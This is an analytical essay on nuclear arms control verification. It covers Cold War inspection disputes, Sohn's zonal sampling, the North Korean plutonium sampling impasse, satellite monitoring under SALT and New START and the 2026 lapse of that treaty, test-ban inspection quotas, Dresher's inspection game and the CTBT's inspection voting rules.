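This resolved much of the 1946 dispute on paper, because verification would accompany the reductions and no stage could begin before its inspectors were ready. But the two sides disagreed about what effective verification had to cover. The American draft included a sentence requiring inspectors to confirm both that the agreed reductions took place and that the forces each state kept did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviet Union refused that sentence and accepted the rest of the draft.

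Suppose a state declares 500 missiles and destroys 100 of them in front of inspectors. The inspectors can confirm the destruction, but if they may not look for other missiles, they cannot tell whether the state has 400 left or 600. They therefore cannot confirm that it is respecting a ceiling of 400. McCloy restated this position in a letter to Zorin. Zorin replied that his government accepted control over disarmament but not over armaments, which he said would amount to legalised espionage.

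Inspectors who counted the remaining 400 missiles would also learn where they were. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, said that access to Soviet territory might yield information about targets and improve the ability to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The transparency–security trade-off here depends on timing, because a state that still relies on its missiles for protection has more to lose from revealing them than one that has already given them up.

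McCloy and Arthur Dean advised Washington to drop the sentence. *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* (McCloy and Dean, 1961) argued that refusing an otherwise acceptable text would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement, and that the United States could keep its position on record through the letter and its own disarmament plan. They also wanted officials to tell the press that this was a limited step and that disarmament was not "just around the corner".

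Neither government was entirely consistent. The CIA's 1951 estimate recommended limits on inspection, partly to avoid disclosing information too early that was reserved for a later phase, which is close to Khrushchev's rule. Coe and Vaynman report that at one point in the freeze talks of the 1960s, the Soviet Union itself proposed inspections of declared missiles and the factories that made them.

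### Sohn's zones

Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, suggested a way for inspectors to check the weapons a state kept without seeing all of them at once. His zonal inspection scheme works as follows:

1. Each state divides its territory into zones. It declares how many weapons it has in each zone, but not where they are.
2. When the first reductions take place, the parties choose one of the zones by lot, or the other side picks it.
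3. The state reveals the locations of its weapons in that zone. Inspectors check them against the declaration and search the rest of the zone for hidden ones, while other inspectors watch the boundary for anything moving in or out.
4. The zone stays open. Each further reduction opens another zone, until the whole country is open at the end of disarmament.

The state draws the boundaries without knowing which zone will be inspected first, so it has an incentive to make the zones similar in military value. It also has to make every zone's declaration accurate, because any zone could be opened to inspection next.

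Suppose a country has ten zones and the parties have opened three at random. If the country has hidden weapons in only one zone, the chance that this zone is among the three is 3 in 10, or 0.3. If it has hidden weapons in three zones, inspectors need to open only one of those three to discover the violation. There are 120 ways to choose three zones out of ten, and 35 of them miss all three guilty zones. The chance of discovery is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. The chances rise as more zones open:

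| Zones opened | Violation in one zone | Violation spread over three zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

These figures assume that inspectors search an open zone perfectly and that nothing leaves it before they arrive. If they found weapons hidden in an open zone only half the time, the chances of detection with three zones open would fall to 0.15 and about 0.40. A cheater's best strategy would be to put everything in one zone, so the scheme works better against violations that need many sites than against a small stockpile in one warehouse.

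The scheme protects the inspected state mainly in the early stages. If 1,000 missiles are spread evenly over the ten zones, and each round removes a tenth of the original force and opens one zone, the state has 700 missiles after three rounds, 490 of them in closed zones. After seven rounds it has 300, but only 90 are in closed zones. The number of missiles whose location is secret falls much faster than the total because the force shrinks while more of the country opens.

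The United States included a version of zonal inspection in the disarmament treaty outline it presented in Geneva in April 1962, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. Random selection reduced how much inspectors would see at first, but in an open zone they would still examine weapons that the state was keeping, which Zorin had refused to allow. Equal zones would also have been hard to draw, since a country has only one capital and may have only one plant of a particular kind.

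### Wiesner's argument

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became Kennedy's science adviser, argued that deeper disarmament requires more inspection. If two states have 1,000 missiles each and one hides another 50, its advantage is 5%. If the limit is 100 each, the same 50 hidden missiles give it a 50% advantage, and if the limit is zero, they make it the only state with missiles.

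On this view, the parties can begin with modest cuts and light inspection, then add access as the cuts deepen. Sohn's zones fit this well because they provide little assurance at first and a great deal later. Wiesner's concern was that the need for inspection would grow as the cuts deepened. The Soviet Union had suggested a similar link in a 1959 disarmament proposal, but because it assumed that inspection would do less harm as states disarmed. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets warned that inspectors could gather damaging information while a state was still armed, so they tied the degree of inspection to the degree of disarmament.

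The Soviet assumption holds only at the very end. A state with 1,000 missiles can reveal the location of 20 without much danger, but a state with only 20 left could lose its whole force in one attack if it revealed them all. Inspection may therefore be both most needed and most dangerous shortly before disarmament is complete. This is one reason to stop at a small force that can survive an attack even if the other side knows where it is.

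Light inspection at the start also makes deeper limits harder to verify later. If outside estimates of the original stockpile could be wrong by 100 missiles, the error is tolerable under a limit of 1,000 but as large as the entire permitted force under a limit of 100. Destroying declared missiles does not reduce this error. Inspectors who arrive only for the deep cuts have to reconstruct what existed years earlier from records that the inspected state wrote and evidence that it has had time to alter. So even if the parties postpone most inspections, they have good reason to preserve production records and physical evidence from the beginning.

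### Sampling in North Korea

Reconstructing past production was the main verification problem in the Six-Party Talks, in which China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States negotiated with North Korea over its nuclear programme. In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its main plutonium facilities at Yongbyon and to declare its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. In return it would receive energy aid, and the United States would move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The agreement did not specify how or when anyone would check the declaration.

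North Korea delivered the declaration in June 2008, after handing over about 18,000 pages of operating records. To check its plutonium figure independently, scientists would have needed samples of the reactor's graphite and of the waste left from separating plutonium, which contain evidence of how much the plant had produced. North Korea knew what such samples could reveal because the IAEA's analysis in 1992 had contradicted its account of how often it had separated plutonium.

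In July 2008 the six governments agreed on site visits, document reviews and interviews with technical staff, and left any other measures to unanimous agreement. The United States wanted a protocol that included sampling before it removed North Korea from the terrorism list. North Korea replied that it had earned removal by making the declaration, and that verification belonged to the final phase, when it would cover the whole peninsula, including South Korea. North Korea stopped disabling the plant in August.

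The United States took North Korea off the list in October and announced that the two countries had an understanding that included sampling. In November North Korea denied this and said it had agreed only to visits, documents and interviews. Talks in December ended without a written protocol. North Korea withdrew from the negotiations in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, and conducted its second nuclear test the next month.

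The limits had some effect without sampling. North Korea shut down the reactor in July 2007 under IAEA monitoring and completed most of the agreed disabling steps with American technicians at the site. Visitors could confirm that the plant had stopped, but not how much plutonium it had already made. Because the 2007 agreement gave no date for sampling, each government could claim that the other was changing the terms. The unwritten understanding of October 2008 made this dispute worse.

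A written date would have removed that ambiguity, but North Korea might have refused to sign an agreement that included one. If the United States had insisted on sampling in October 2007, it might have learned a year earlier that North Korea would refuse, but it might also have lost the disablement work at Yongbyon. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant, a second route to a bomb that samples from the plutonium facilities were not designed to measure.

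## What remote monitoring can verify without inspectors

In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles without admitting any inspectors. They chose limits that satellites could check and promised not to obstruct each other's satellites. On-site access was not enough in North Korea, where technicians working inside the plant at Yongbyon could not establish how much plutonium it had made.

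### The two rules of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on the same day in May 1972. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and the ABM Treaty restricted defences against them. Both agreements relied on national technical means (NTM) for verification. Both prohibited each side from interfering with the other's NTM, for instance by blinding a satellite, and from using deliberate concealment to impede verification.

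The second rule made concealment itself a violation. If a state covered a row of silos, the other side could object without proving what was underneath. But neither treaty required a state to change how it already built or repaired weapons, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines indoors could keep doing so.

The best-known test of the ABM Treaty involved a Soviet radar. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The photographs revealed the radar before it could operate, but they could not establish its purpose. The Soviet government insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

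SALT II, signed in 1979, never entered into force because the US Senate did not ratify it. Morić and Korda point out that both countries nevertheless observed its provisions until 1986, monitoring each other with satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. The Reagan administration did accuse the Soviet Union of several violations, including encrypting data from missile tests, but the limits on launchers largely held.

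### What analysts can count from orbit

Remote monitoring works best on objects that are large, fixed and slow to build. The hole for an American Minuteman missile silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth on the surface. In 2021, several groups of non-governmental analysts used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Sites that nobody has found are missing from this record, but hiding a whole silo field would clearly be very difficult.

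Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are harder to follow, but states build them in a few specialised plants whose locations are widely known, so analysts can watch what comes out. Large AI data centres are also fixed and slow to build, which is why proposals for compute agreements include satellite images.

Optical satellites take photographs, which need daylight and clear skies. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the reflections, so they work at night and through cloud, and they are good at picking out metal objects. Analysts can also compare the radar signal from two passes to find disturbed ground, such as fresh vehicle tracks, which shows that something moved between the passes but not what it was.

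The detail in a photograph depends on its resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. Good commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. American military satellites can reach at least 10 centimetres, as President Trump revealed in 2019 when he tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch. The difference matters for identifying which American B-52 bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Those bombers have a fin on each side that the others lack, and each fin is about 30 centimetres long, or a single pixel in a good commercial image. In one commercial photograph of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the shapes inside were missile canisters or protective water seals.

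Analysts can sometimes learn more from satellite images of the work around a launcher than from images of the launcher itself. A 2000 Sandia National Laboratories study estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 missile into its silo takes about 12 hours and needs heavy vehicles and extra security. Images with a resolution of a few metres are enough to show the vehicles. But satellite orbits are predictable, so a state could load its missiles between passes unless the other side's satellites passed over more often than every 12 hours.

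### Morić and Korda's first step

Morić and Korda published their proposal in November 2025, three months before New START was due to expire. They judged that Russia would not readmit inspectors soon and asked how much of the treaty's verification could continue without them. The United States and Russia could adopt the plan as a treaty or as an informal arrangement, which would not need ratification.

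In the first step, both states would reaffirm New START's limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. They would resume telling each other the number, type and location of their deployed weapons, and notify each other when they produced or eliminated one. They would also keep the rule against interfering with national technical means of verification (NTM), and a joint commission would deal with technical disputes.

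These measures are all familiar, and none requires foreign inspectors on a base. Most of the verification would probably depend on the data exchange. If Russia declares 18 mobile launchers at a base, with none away on patrol, an analyst who sees 25 has found a discrepancy. But the data exchange does little to verify the warhead limit, because a satellite cannot check the number of warheads declared for a missile in a closed silo.

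### The second step: opening, marking and uncovering

The second step narrows that gap with cooperative technical means. The inspecting state would name a silo, or a submarine in port, and a period of time. The host would then open the door or hatch as a satellite passed overhead, to show whether a missile was inside. New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it held a missile.

The host could make an honest display easier to read by lighting the silo, painting the missile's cover in a distinctive colour or placing radar reflectors in empty silos. A dishonest host might use a false cover to make a loaded silo look empty. Morić and Korda think that 10-centimetre images could probably distinguish this deception from an honest display in good conditions, though their confidence would depend on how sophisticated the decoys were.

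One proposal would mark bombers and mobile launchers with codes large enough to read from orbit. Radar satellites would monitor an air base in any weather, and software would count and classify the aircraft. When the sky cleared, an optical satellite would read the codes so that analysts could compare them with the declaration. Without codes, analysts who counted bombers at two bases in different weeks could not rule out having counted the same aircraft twice.

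Mobile launchers need more protection because they survive an attack by being hard to find. A launcher could therefore carry its mark at the base and remove or cover it before going on patrol. Analysts still could not confirm the total number of launchers, but New START's inspectors had a similar difficulty. After they named a base to visit, the host had an hour before it had to stop movements there, and Russia often had time to drive its launchers out.

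The most ambitious measure is to count a missile's warheads using satellite images. The host would remove the cover from the front of a chosen missile to expose its re-entry vehicles. Analysts could not work out the vehicles' exact dimensions or materials from a few hundred kilometres away, which protects the design.

Remote monitoring also could not show whether a re-entry vehicle held a real warhead or was a decoy. Morić and Korda argue that this matters little, because the count still sets an upper limit and a state gains almost nothing by passing off a decoy as a warhead. New START also counted re-entry vehicles regardless of what was in them, but its inspectors had one advantage, because they could use radiation detectors to check an object the host described as non-nuclear.

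Timing is a bigger weakness. Under New START, inspectors kept the vehicles and lifting equipment in sight while a crew moved the front of the missile, so that nobody could remove a re-entry vehicle on the way. A satellite would record only the result, and only briefly. Morić and Korda reply that the host would not learn which missile to uncover until it was too late to alter it. But the host needs enough notice to open the silo and uncover the missile, and in that time a crew might be able to take something off it.

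Remote displays disrupt a base less than visits do, so an agreement could allow more of them. The extra checks would help much more against a large violation than a small one. Suppose a state has 300 missiles and 30 of them carry more warheads than it has declared. Ten random checks, the most that New START allowed in a year, have about a 66% chance of including at least one of the 30, and thirty checks have about a 96% chance. If the state has overloaded only three missiles, the chances are about 10% and 27%. These figures assume that every display is genuine.

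### Stored warheads and the return of inspectors

New START did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and its inspectors could not enter the storage sites. Morić and Korda suggest closing such sites to undeclared heavy traffic and using radar satellites to look for signs of movement. The host country could cover the access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that a passing lorry would leave a trace. Concrete blocks in front of the bunkers would force anyone removing weapons to bring in heavy equipment first. The host could still remove a few warheads unnoticed, because satellites do not watch the sites continuously.

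Inspectors would return only if relations improved. They would start with sites a state had declared free of nuclear weapons, where they would be unlikely to see anything sensitive. After they had confirmed that a site was empty, satellites could watch it for new construction or large deliveries. Later visits could provide a baseline for stored warheads and new types of missile.

This order is politically realistic, but it puts baseline inspections last, although they would be most useful at the start. The delay is less of a problem for the United States and Russia because New START left them with years of inspection results and notifications, although this information gets older every year. China has never been party to an agreement limiting its long-range nuclear weapons. Morić and Korda hope it might eventually join, but analysts would then have to start with whatever they had worked out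 from outside the country.

Morić and Korda are inconsistent about how well the full scheme would perform. They write in one place that it could provide the same transparency as New START. Elsewhere they give a more defensible estimate, that the chance of detection would be lower at first and improve as analysts learned what normal activity looked like.

### The test after inspections stopped

Events under New START have already tested the weakest form of remote monitoring, in which the observed state does not help at all. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, objecting to American visits to its nuclear sites while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. It stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay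 within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (January 2025) assessed Russian compliance during 2024. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It judged that Russia was probably close to that limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. The department called this a serious compliance concern but did not consider Russia's violations a threat to American national security.

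The two findings are compatible. To add 300 warheads, two to a missile, Russian crews would have had to open 150 missiles, with cranes and guarded vehicles at each one, and analysts would probably have noticed the unusual amount of work. Adding ten warheads would have taken five such operations, which analysts could easily have mistaken for maintenance.

The U.S. State Department also said it had lost Russia's declarations and notifications, as well as the inspectors' warhead counts. The declarations, made twice a year, had given analysts a starting figure for deployed warheads. The notifications had shown when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long-term repair, either of which changes the total. National technical means (NTM) could not supply all this information on their own. Restoring these measures would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

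Morić and Korda quote the favourable finding but not the doubts about warheads, and conclude that remote monitoring can detect significant violations, especially in the number of missiles and bombers. Their conclusion is reasonable for launchers, but the case is a limited test of remote monitoring. Analysts had twelve years of Russian data to build on, and the assessment came less than two years after the data stopped. Russia had promised to respect the limits and may not have been trying to hide anything large. Nobody outside the Russian government can compare the assessment with the true figure, and further details of the American findings are in a classified annex.

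### Whether satellites can verify a warhead ceiling

Critics of New START drew a much harsher conclusion from the same report. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, said that if the United States could no longer monitor compliance, the phrase "a small number" was obvious "gaslighting". On this view, a government that cannot count the warheads has no basis for saying any excess is small.

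Despite this objection, analysts can put a rough upper bound on the excess without knowing the exact figure, because large changes require visible work. It is not publicly known how rough that bound is, since the department did not define "large-scale". The critics are right that satellites alone could not verify the limit New START set, which applied to the number of warheads on each missile on a given day.

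An agreement could instead set limits using assigned warhead counts rather than actual ones. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever weapons were available for it, so nobody had to look inside the aircraft. Morić and Korda suggest similarly counting each type of missile as a fixed number of warheads, so that analysts would need to count only the missiles. SALT II used a related rule that counted any launcher of a type tested with multiple warheads as having them.

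It is difficult to choose how many warheads to count per missile. A state might have 500 missiles that can each carry four warheads but currently carry two, for a real total of 1,000. If each missile counts as four warheads, the official total is 2,000, and under a ceiling of 1,550 the state must give up 113 missiles even though its real total is far below the ceiling. If each missile counts as two, the state complies, but it could double its real total to 2,000 without breaking the agreement.

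A high number therefore protects the other side against hidden warheads but penalizes states that load their missiles lightly. A low number is easier to accept but leaves hidden capacity unregulated. So a counting rule can make a ceiling verifiable from orbit, but the ceiling may no longer limit what the parties care about. For two states with similar missiles, a high number seems better because it would affect both about equally.

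### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. In September 2025, President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to its limits for another year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January he told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, "it expires", and that he would get a better agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that even a legal extension would not have helped the United States. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* reports that his reasons were China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, neither of which the treaty restricted.

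Reports at the time of the expiry suggested an informal deal to observe the limits for six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that it was hard to imagine an informal extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The Antiwar.com article *State Department Official* reports that an American official later denied there was a "gentlemen's agreement". That leaves a promise by Russian officials, noted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, that their country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

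In Morić and Korda's terms, the United States and Russia have not taken even the first step. They have no agreed limits, exchange no data on their forces and conduct no inspections. New START's ban on interfering with satellites and concealing weapons from them has also lapsed. When Morić and Korda wrote, the two countries were still notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. On the day New START expired, they also agreed to restore high-level military contacts, but these do not provide any verification.

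Satellites are worst at detecting the most likely form of growth, which is adding warheads to missiles that both countries already have. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that this could double the two countries' deployed arsenals within a few years. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned Congress that Russia could pull ahead if the United States started a race to add warheads.

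Outside estimates are too uncertain to show whether this has begun. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that SIPRI put Russia's deployed warheads at 1,796 in January 2026. That is above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

The public may also learn less about how well remote monitoring works. While the treaty was in force, the US government had to certify every year that its satellites and other NTM were good enough to monitor Russian compliance, and to send Congress a detailed report on the treaty's implementation. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* urges Congress to close the oversight gaps left by the treaty's expiry.

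In November 2026, before meeting Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that inspections in the United States, Russia and China would be possible under an agreement to reduce their arsenals, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump Open to Nuclear Inspections in the US, Russia and China*. China had already rejected reports that it was discussing mutual visits to nuclear facilities with the United States.

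The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders' declaration of 19 November promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. On 20 November the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* quotes him as calling the declaration a possible starting point. In early December 2026, each country was still relying on what it could observe of the others from outside.

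## When a remote signal justifies an inspection

Remote monitoring sometimes shows that something happened without showing what it was, so the parties have to agree on how much evidence should trigger a visit. If the trigger is very sensitive, inspectors mostly go to innocent sites and the host begins to suspect espionage, but a less sensitive trigger gives a violator a better chance of escaping detection. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this for five years while they tried to ban nuclear tests.

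### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Countries could detect atmospheric and underwater explosions from far away. But an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Khrushchev often said that three visits a year were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, on American arms control policy under Kennedy.

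According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States was suggesting 20. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev revived it in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* records that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman over dinner that the only remaining difference was the number of inspections.

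Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had spoken informally twice with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviet side came away believing that the United States would settle for two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, supported Dean and pointed out that even eight to ten was a large concession from the 12 to 20 the United States had previously insisted on.

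The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year in February 1963. In April the American and British ambassadors in Moscow reportedly proposed a fixed total of inspections spread over seven years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, put the total at 30, or slightly more than four a year.

The two governments also disagreed about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev had implied that inspectors should visit only regions that normally have earthquakes. Kennedy replied that an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be even more suspicious. He accepted that such a tremor might happen to be near a secret military site. He offered precautions against spying on the journey, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place.

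Khrushchev hoped that unmanned seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", would reduce the need for visits, and suggested three locations for them in the Soviet Union. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the most active earthquake zones. Stations at those sites would help detect more tremors, but would do little to identify which ones were earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent for that purpose, and periodic visits by observers with portable seismometers to check the readings. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations.

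When the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev said he would no longer allow any inspections. Within ten days the negotiators agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The parties limited only what they could verify from outside, as the United States and the Soviet Union did again with missile launchers in 1972. Both countries could keep testing underground, and by August American officials were preparing for larger underground explosions.

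According to an article in War on the Rocks, the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy support this. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that he considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to two or three visits only to reach an agreement. Kennedy cited Congress's concern as one reason for insisting on inspections. In The Harvard Crimson, a critic of the American position argued that detection had improved and that, by asking for only seven visits, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few. That conclusion is too strong, because a government may also lower its demand to get a deal.

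### How often a warning is right

Suppose that an agreement covers 200 sites and that two of them are violating it. A remote check flags 90% of violators, but also 5% of innocent sites. Inspectors then visit every flagged site. A visit detects 95% of violations and wrongly reports one at 1% of innocent sites. On average, the results are as follows:

| Stage | Violating sites | Innocent sites | Share in violation |
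|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Sites with a remote flag | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Sites where a visit confirms a violation | 1.71 | 0.10 | 94.5% |

The remote check is fairly accurate, but only 15% of its flags are correct. There are 99 innocent sites for every violator, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than the two violators can produce correct ones. In this example, a flag is a good reason to inspect a site, but not to accuse its owner.

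The remote check also makes the inspectors' findings more reliable. Without it, inspectors would visit all 200 sites and report about 1.9 real violations and 1.98 false ones, so only 49% of the reported violations would be real. However, checking remotely first lowers the share of violators caught from 95% to 85.5%, because inspectors never visit the violators that the remote check misses.

Kennedy's point about regions without earthquakes follows from the same arithmetic, because a signal is much stronger evidence where innocent causes are rare. If innocent sites set off the remote check a tenth as often, at 0.5%, the share of correct flags rises from 15% to about 65%.

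These figures assume that errors in the two checks are unrelated. But whatever makes an innocent site look suspicious from outside may also mislead inspectors. If they wrongly reported violations at 10% of flagged innocent sites, only about 63% of the violations they reported would be real.

A quota may also prevent inspectors from visiting every flagged site. Suppose the remote check has flagged 12 sites, including both violators. If inspectors choose sites at random, the Soviet number of three visits gives them a 45% chance of reaching at least one violator, and the American number of seven gives them an 85% chance.

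### Dresher's inspection game

Random choice works if all the suspicious cases are known at once. But tremors occur one after another, and an inspector has to decide about each before knowing what will come next. The host can also count the visits, so once inspectors have used up the year's quota, a violator can test without risking an inspection until the next year.

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the American research institute RAND, analysed this problem in 1962. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field of inspection games to arms control problems of the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) restates Dresher's game and gives a more general solution.

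The game has *n* events and *m* inspections. The inspected state may commit one violation, during an event of its choice. At each event the state decides whether to violate while the inspector decides whether to visit, and neither knows the other's choice. The inspector's payoff is +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs. The state's payoff is the opposite.

With two events and one inspection, the inspector's payoffs depend on what happens at the first event:

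| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector visits at the first event and the state has complied, no inspections remain, so the state can safely violate at the second event. If the inspector waits and the state complies, the inspector can still visit at the second event, so the state has no reason to violate then.

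Either choice is a mistake if the state can predict it, so the inspector should choose at random. Let *p* be the probability of visiting at the first event. If the state complies at that event, the inspector's average payoff is −*p*. If the state violates, it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The inspector does best by making these equal, since otherwise the state would choose whichever was worse for the inspector:

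−*p* = 2*p* − 1, so *p* = 1/3

The value of the game to the inspector is therefore −1/3. A similar calculation shows that the state should violate at the first event with probability 1/3. If both play this way, the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9 and misses one with probability 4/9. The state never violates in the remaining 4/9 of cases.

For any number of events, and fewer inspections than events, the value is

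−C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. For ten events and three inspections, this is −84/176, or about −0.48. With seven inspections it is −36/968, or about −0.04.

| Inspections for ten events | Value to the inspector | Probability of visiting at the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.26 |
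| 4 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| 7 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

The value is an average payoff, not the chance that a violation goes undetected. Seven inspections remove nearly all of the violator's advantage, while three leave about half of it. In every row, the inspector is less likely to visit the first event than if visits were spread evenly (0.48 instead of 0.70 with seven inspections), and so tends to save visits for later.

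These results depend heavily on the number of unexplained events. If there are a hundred, the value is about −0.94 with three inspections and −0.86 with seven, so the inspector gains little either way. If better seismology reduces the number of unexplained events from ten to five, three inspections give a value of −0.15, which is better than five inspections for ten events. This partly supports the argument in The Harvard Crimson that better detection could replace visits. But Wiesner advised Kennedy that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes for automatic stations to make inspections unnecessary.

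Dresher's game also makes several assumptions that would rarely hold exactly:

- Both sides know in advance how many events there will be.
- All events look equally suspicious.
- The state violates at most once.
- A visit always reveals a violation and never produces a false alarm.

Inspectors would do better than the formula suggests if they could pick out the most suspicious tremors, and worse if they might miss a violation during a visit. A state could also set off harmless explosions to use up the quota.

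Von Stengel's version lets the penalty for getting caught vary. If the penalty is three times as large as the gain from a successful violation, the value of three inspections for ten events improves from −0.48 to about −0.23. Severe penalties can therefore replace some inspections, provided governments would really impose them.

An inspector can also gain by committing in advance to the probability of a visit, an idea that von Stengel credits to the mathematician Michael Maschler. If the inspected state believes the commitment, it complies as long as any inspections remain. A government would find this hard to arrange, because it would have to decide at random whether to investigate a tremor that its own analysts found alarming.

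### Voting to start an inspection

The inspector in Dresher's game can visit at will, but governments negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the 1990s had to decide whether one state's suspicion should be enough to send inspectors. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty's verification rules, the treaty leaves accusations to states because its technical staff may not judge whether a state has complied.

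The United States preferred a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless a majority of the 51 states on the Executive Council voted to stop it. American officials worried that evidence of an explosion might disappear while diplomats argued. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel were among the states that wanted a "green light" system, in which the Council would have to approve each inspection. They feared that rivals would use inspection requests to harass them or spy on military sites.

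The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations, describes several attempts at a compromise. Iran proposed that an inspection begin unless three-quarters of the Council objected, but that a longer and more intrusive second phase need approval from two-thirds. In May 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, suggested requiring a simple majority (26 votes) to start an inspection. The United States said it could accept this. China wanted two-thirds (34 votes) and made clear that it would not sign without a change. In August, after direct talks between the two countries, the United States accepted a requirement of 30 votes.

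The treaty combines this green light with a strict timetable. The accused state has 72 hours to explain the event. The Council must vote within 96 hours of receiving the request, and inspectors should arrive within a week of it. After the first, limited phase of the inspection, a red light applies, which means the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. Drilling, however, needs a majority vote in favour.

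Under the 30-vote rule, 22 members can block an inspection just by abstaining. Because abstentions count against the request, a government that abstains to avoid offending either side in effect supports the accused state. The rule protects states against harassment, but the requesting state has to persuade governments with little interest in the dispute, and it has four days to do so.

### National intelligence as evidence

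The negotiators also disagreed about what evidence a state could use to request an inspection. China and Pakistan wanted inspection requests to rely only on the treaty's own network of sensors, whose data every member can examine. They argued that national technical means (NTM) belonged to a few powerful states, which could choose what to reveal. Pakistan accepted, though, that an accused state should be able to use NTM evidence in its own defence.

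The United States called the exclusion of national technical means a "treaty breaker". A state that knew where the international sensors were could design a test to escape them, but it could not plan around another country's secret sensors. American officials also had a domestic reason, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were expected to tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable if they could not use their own information.

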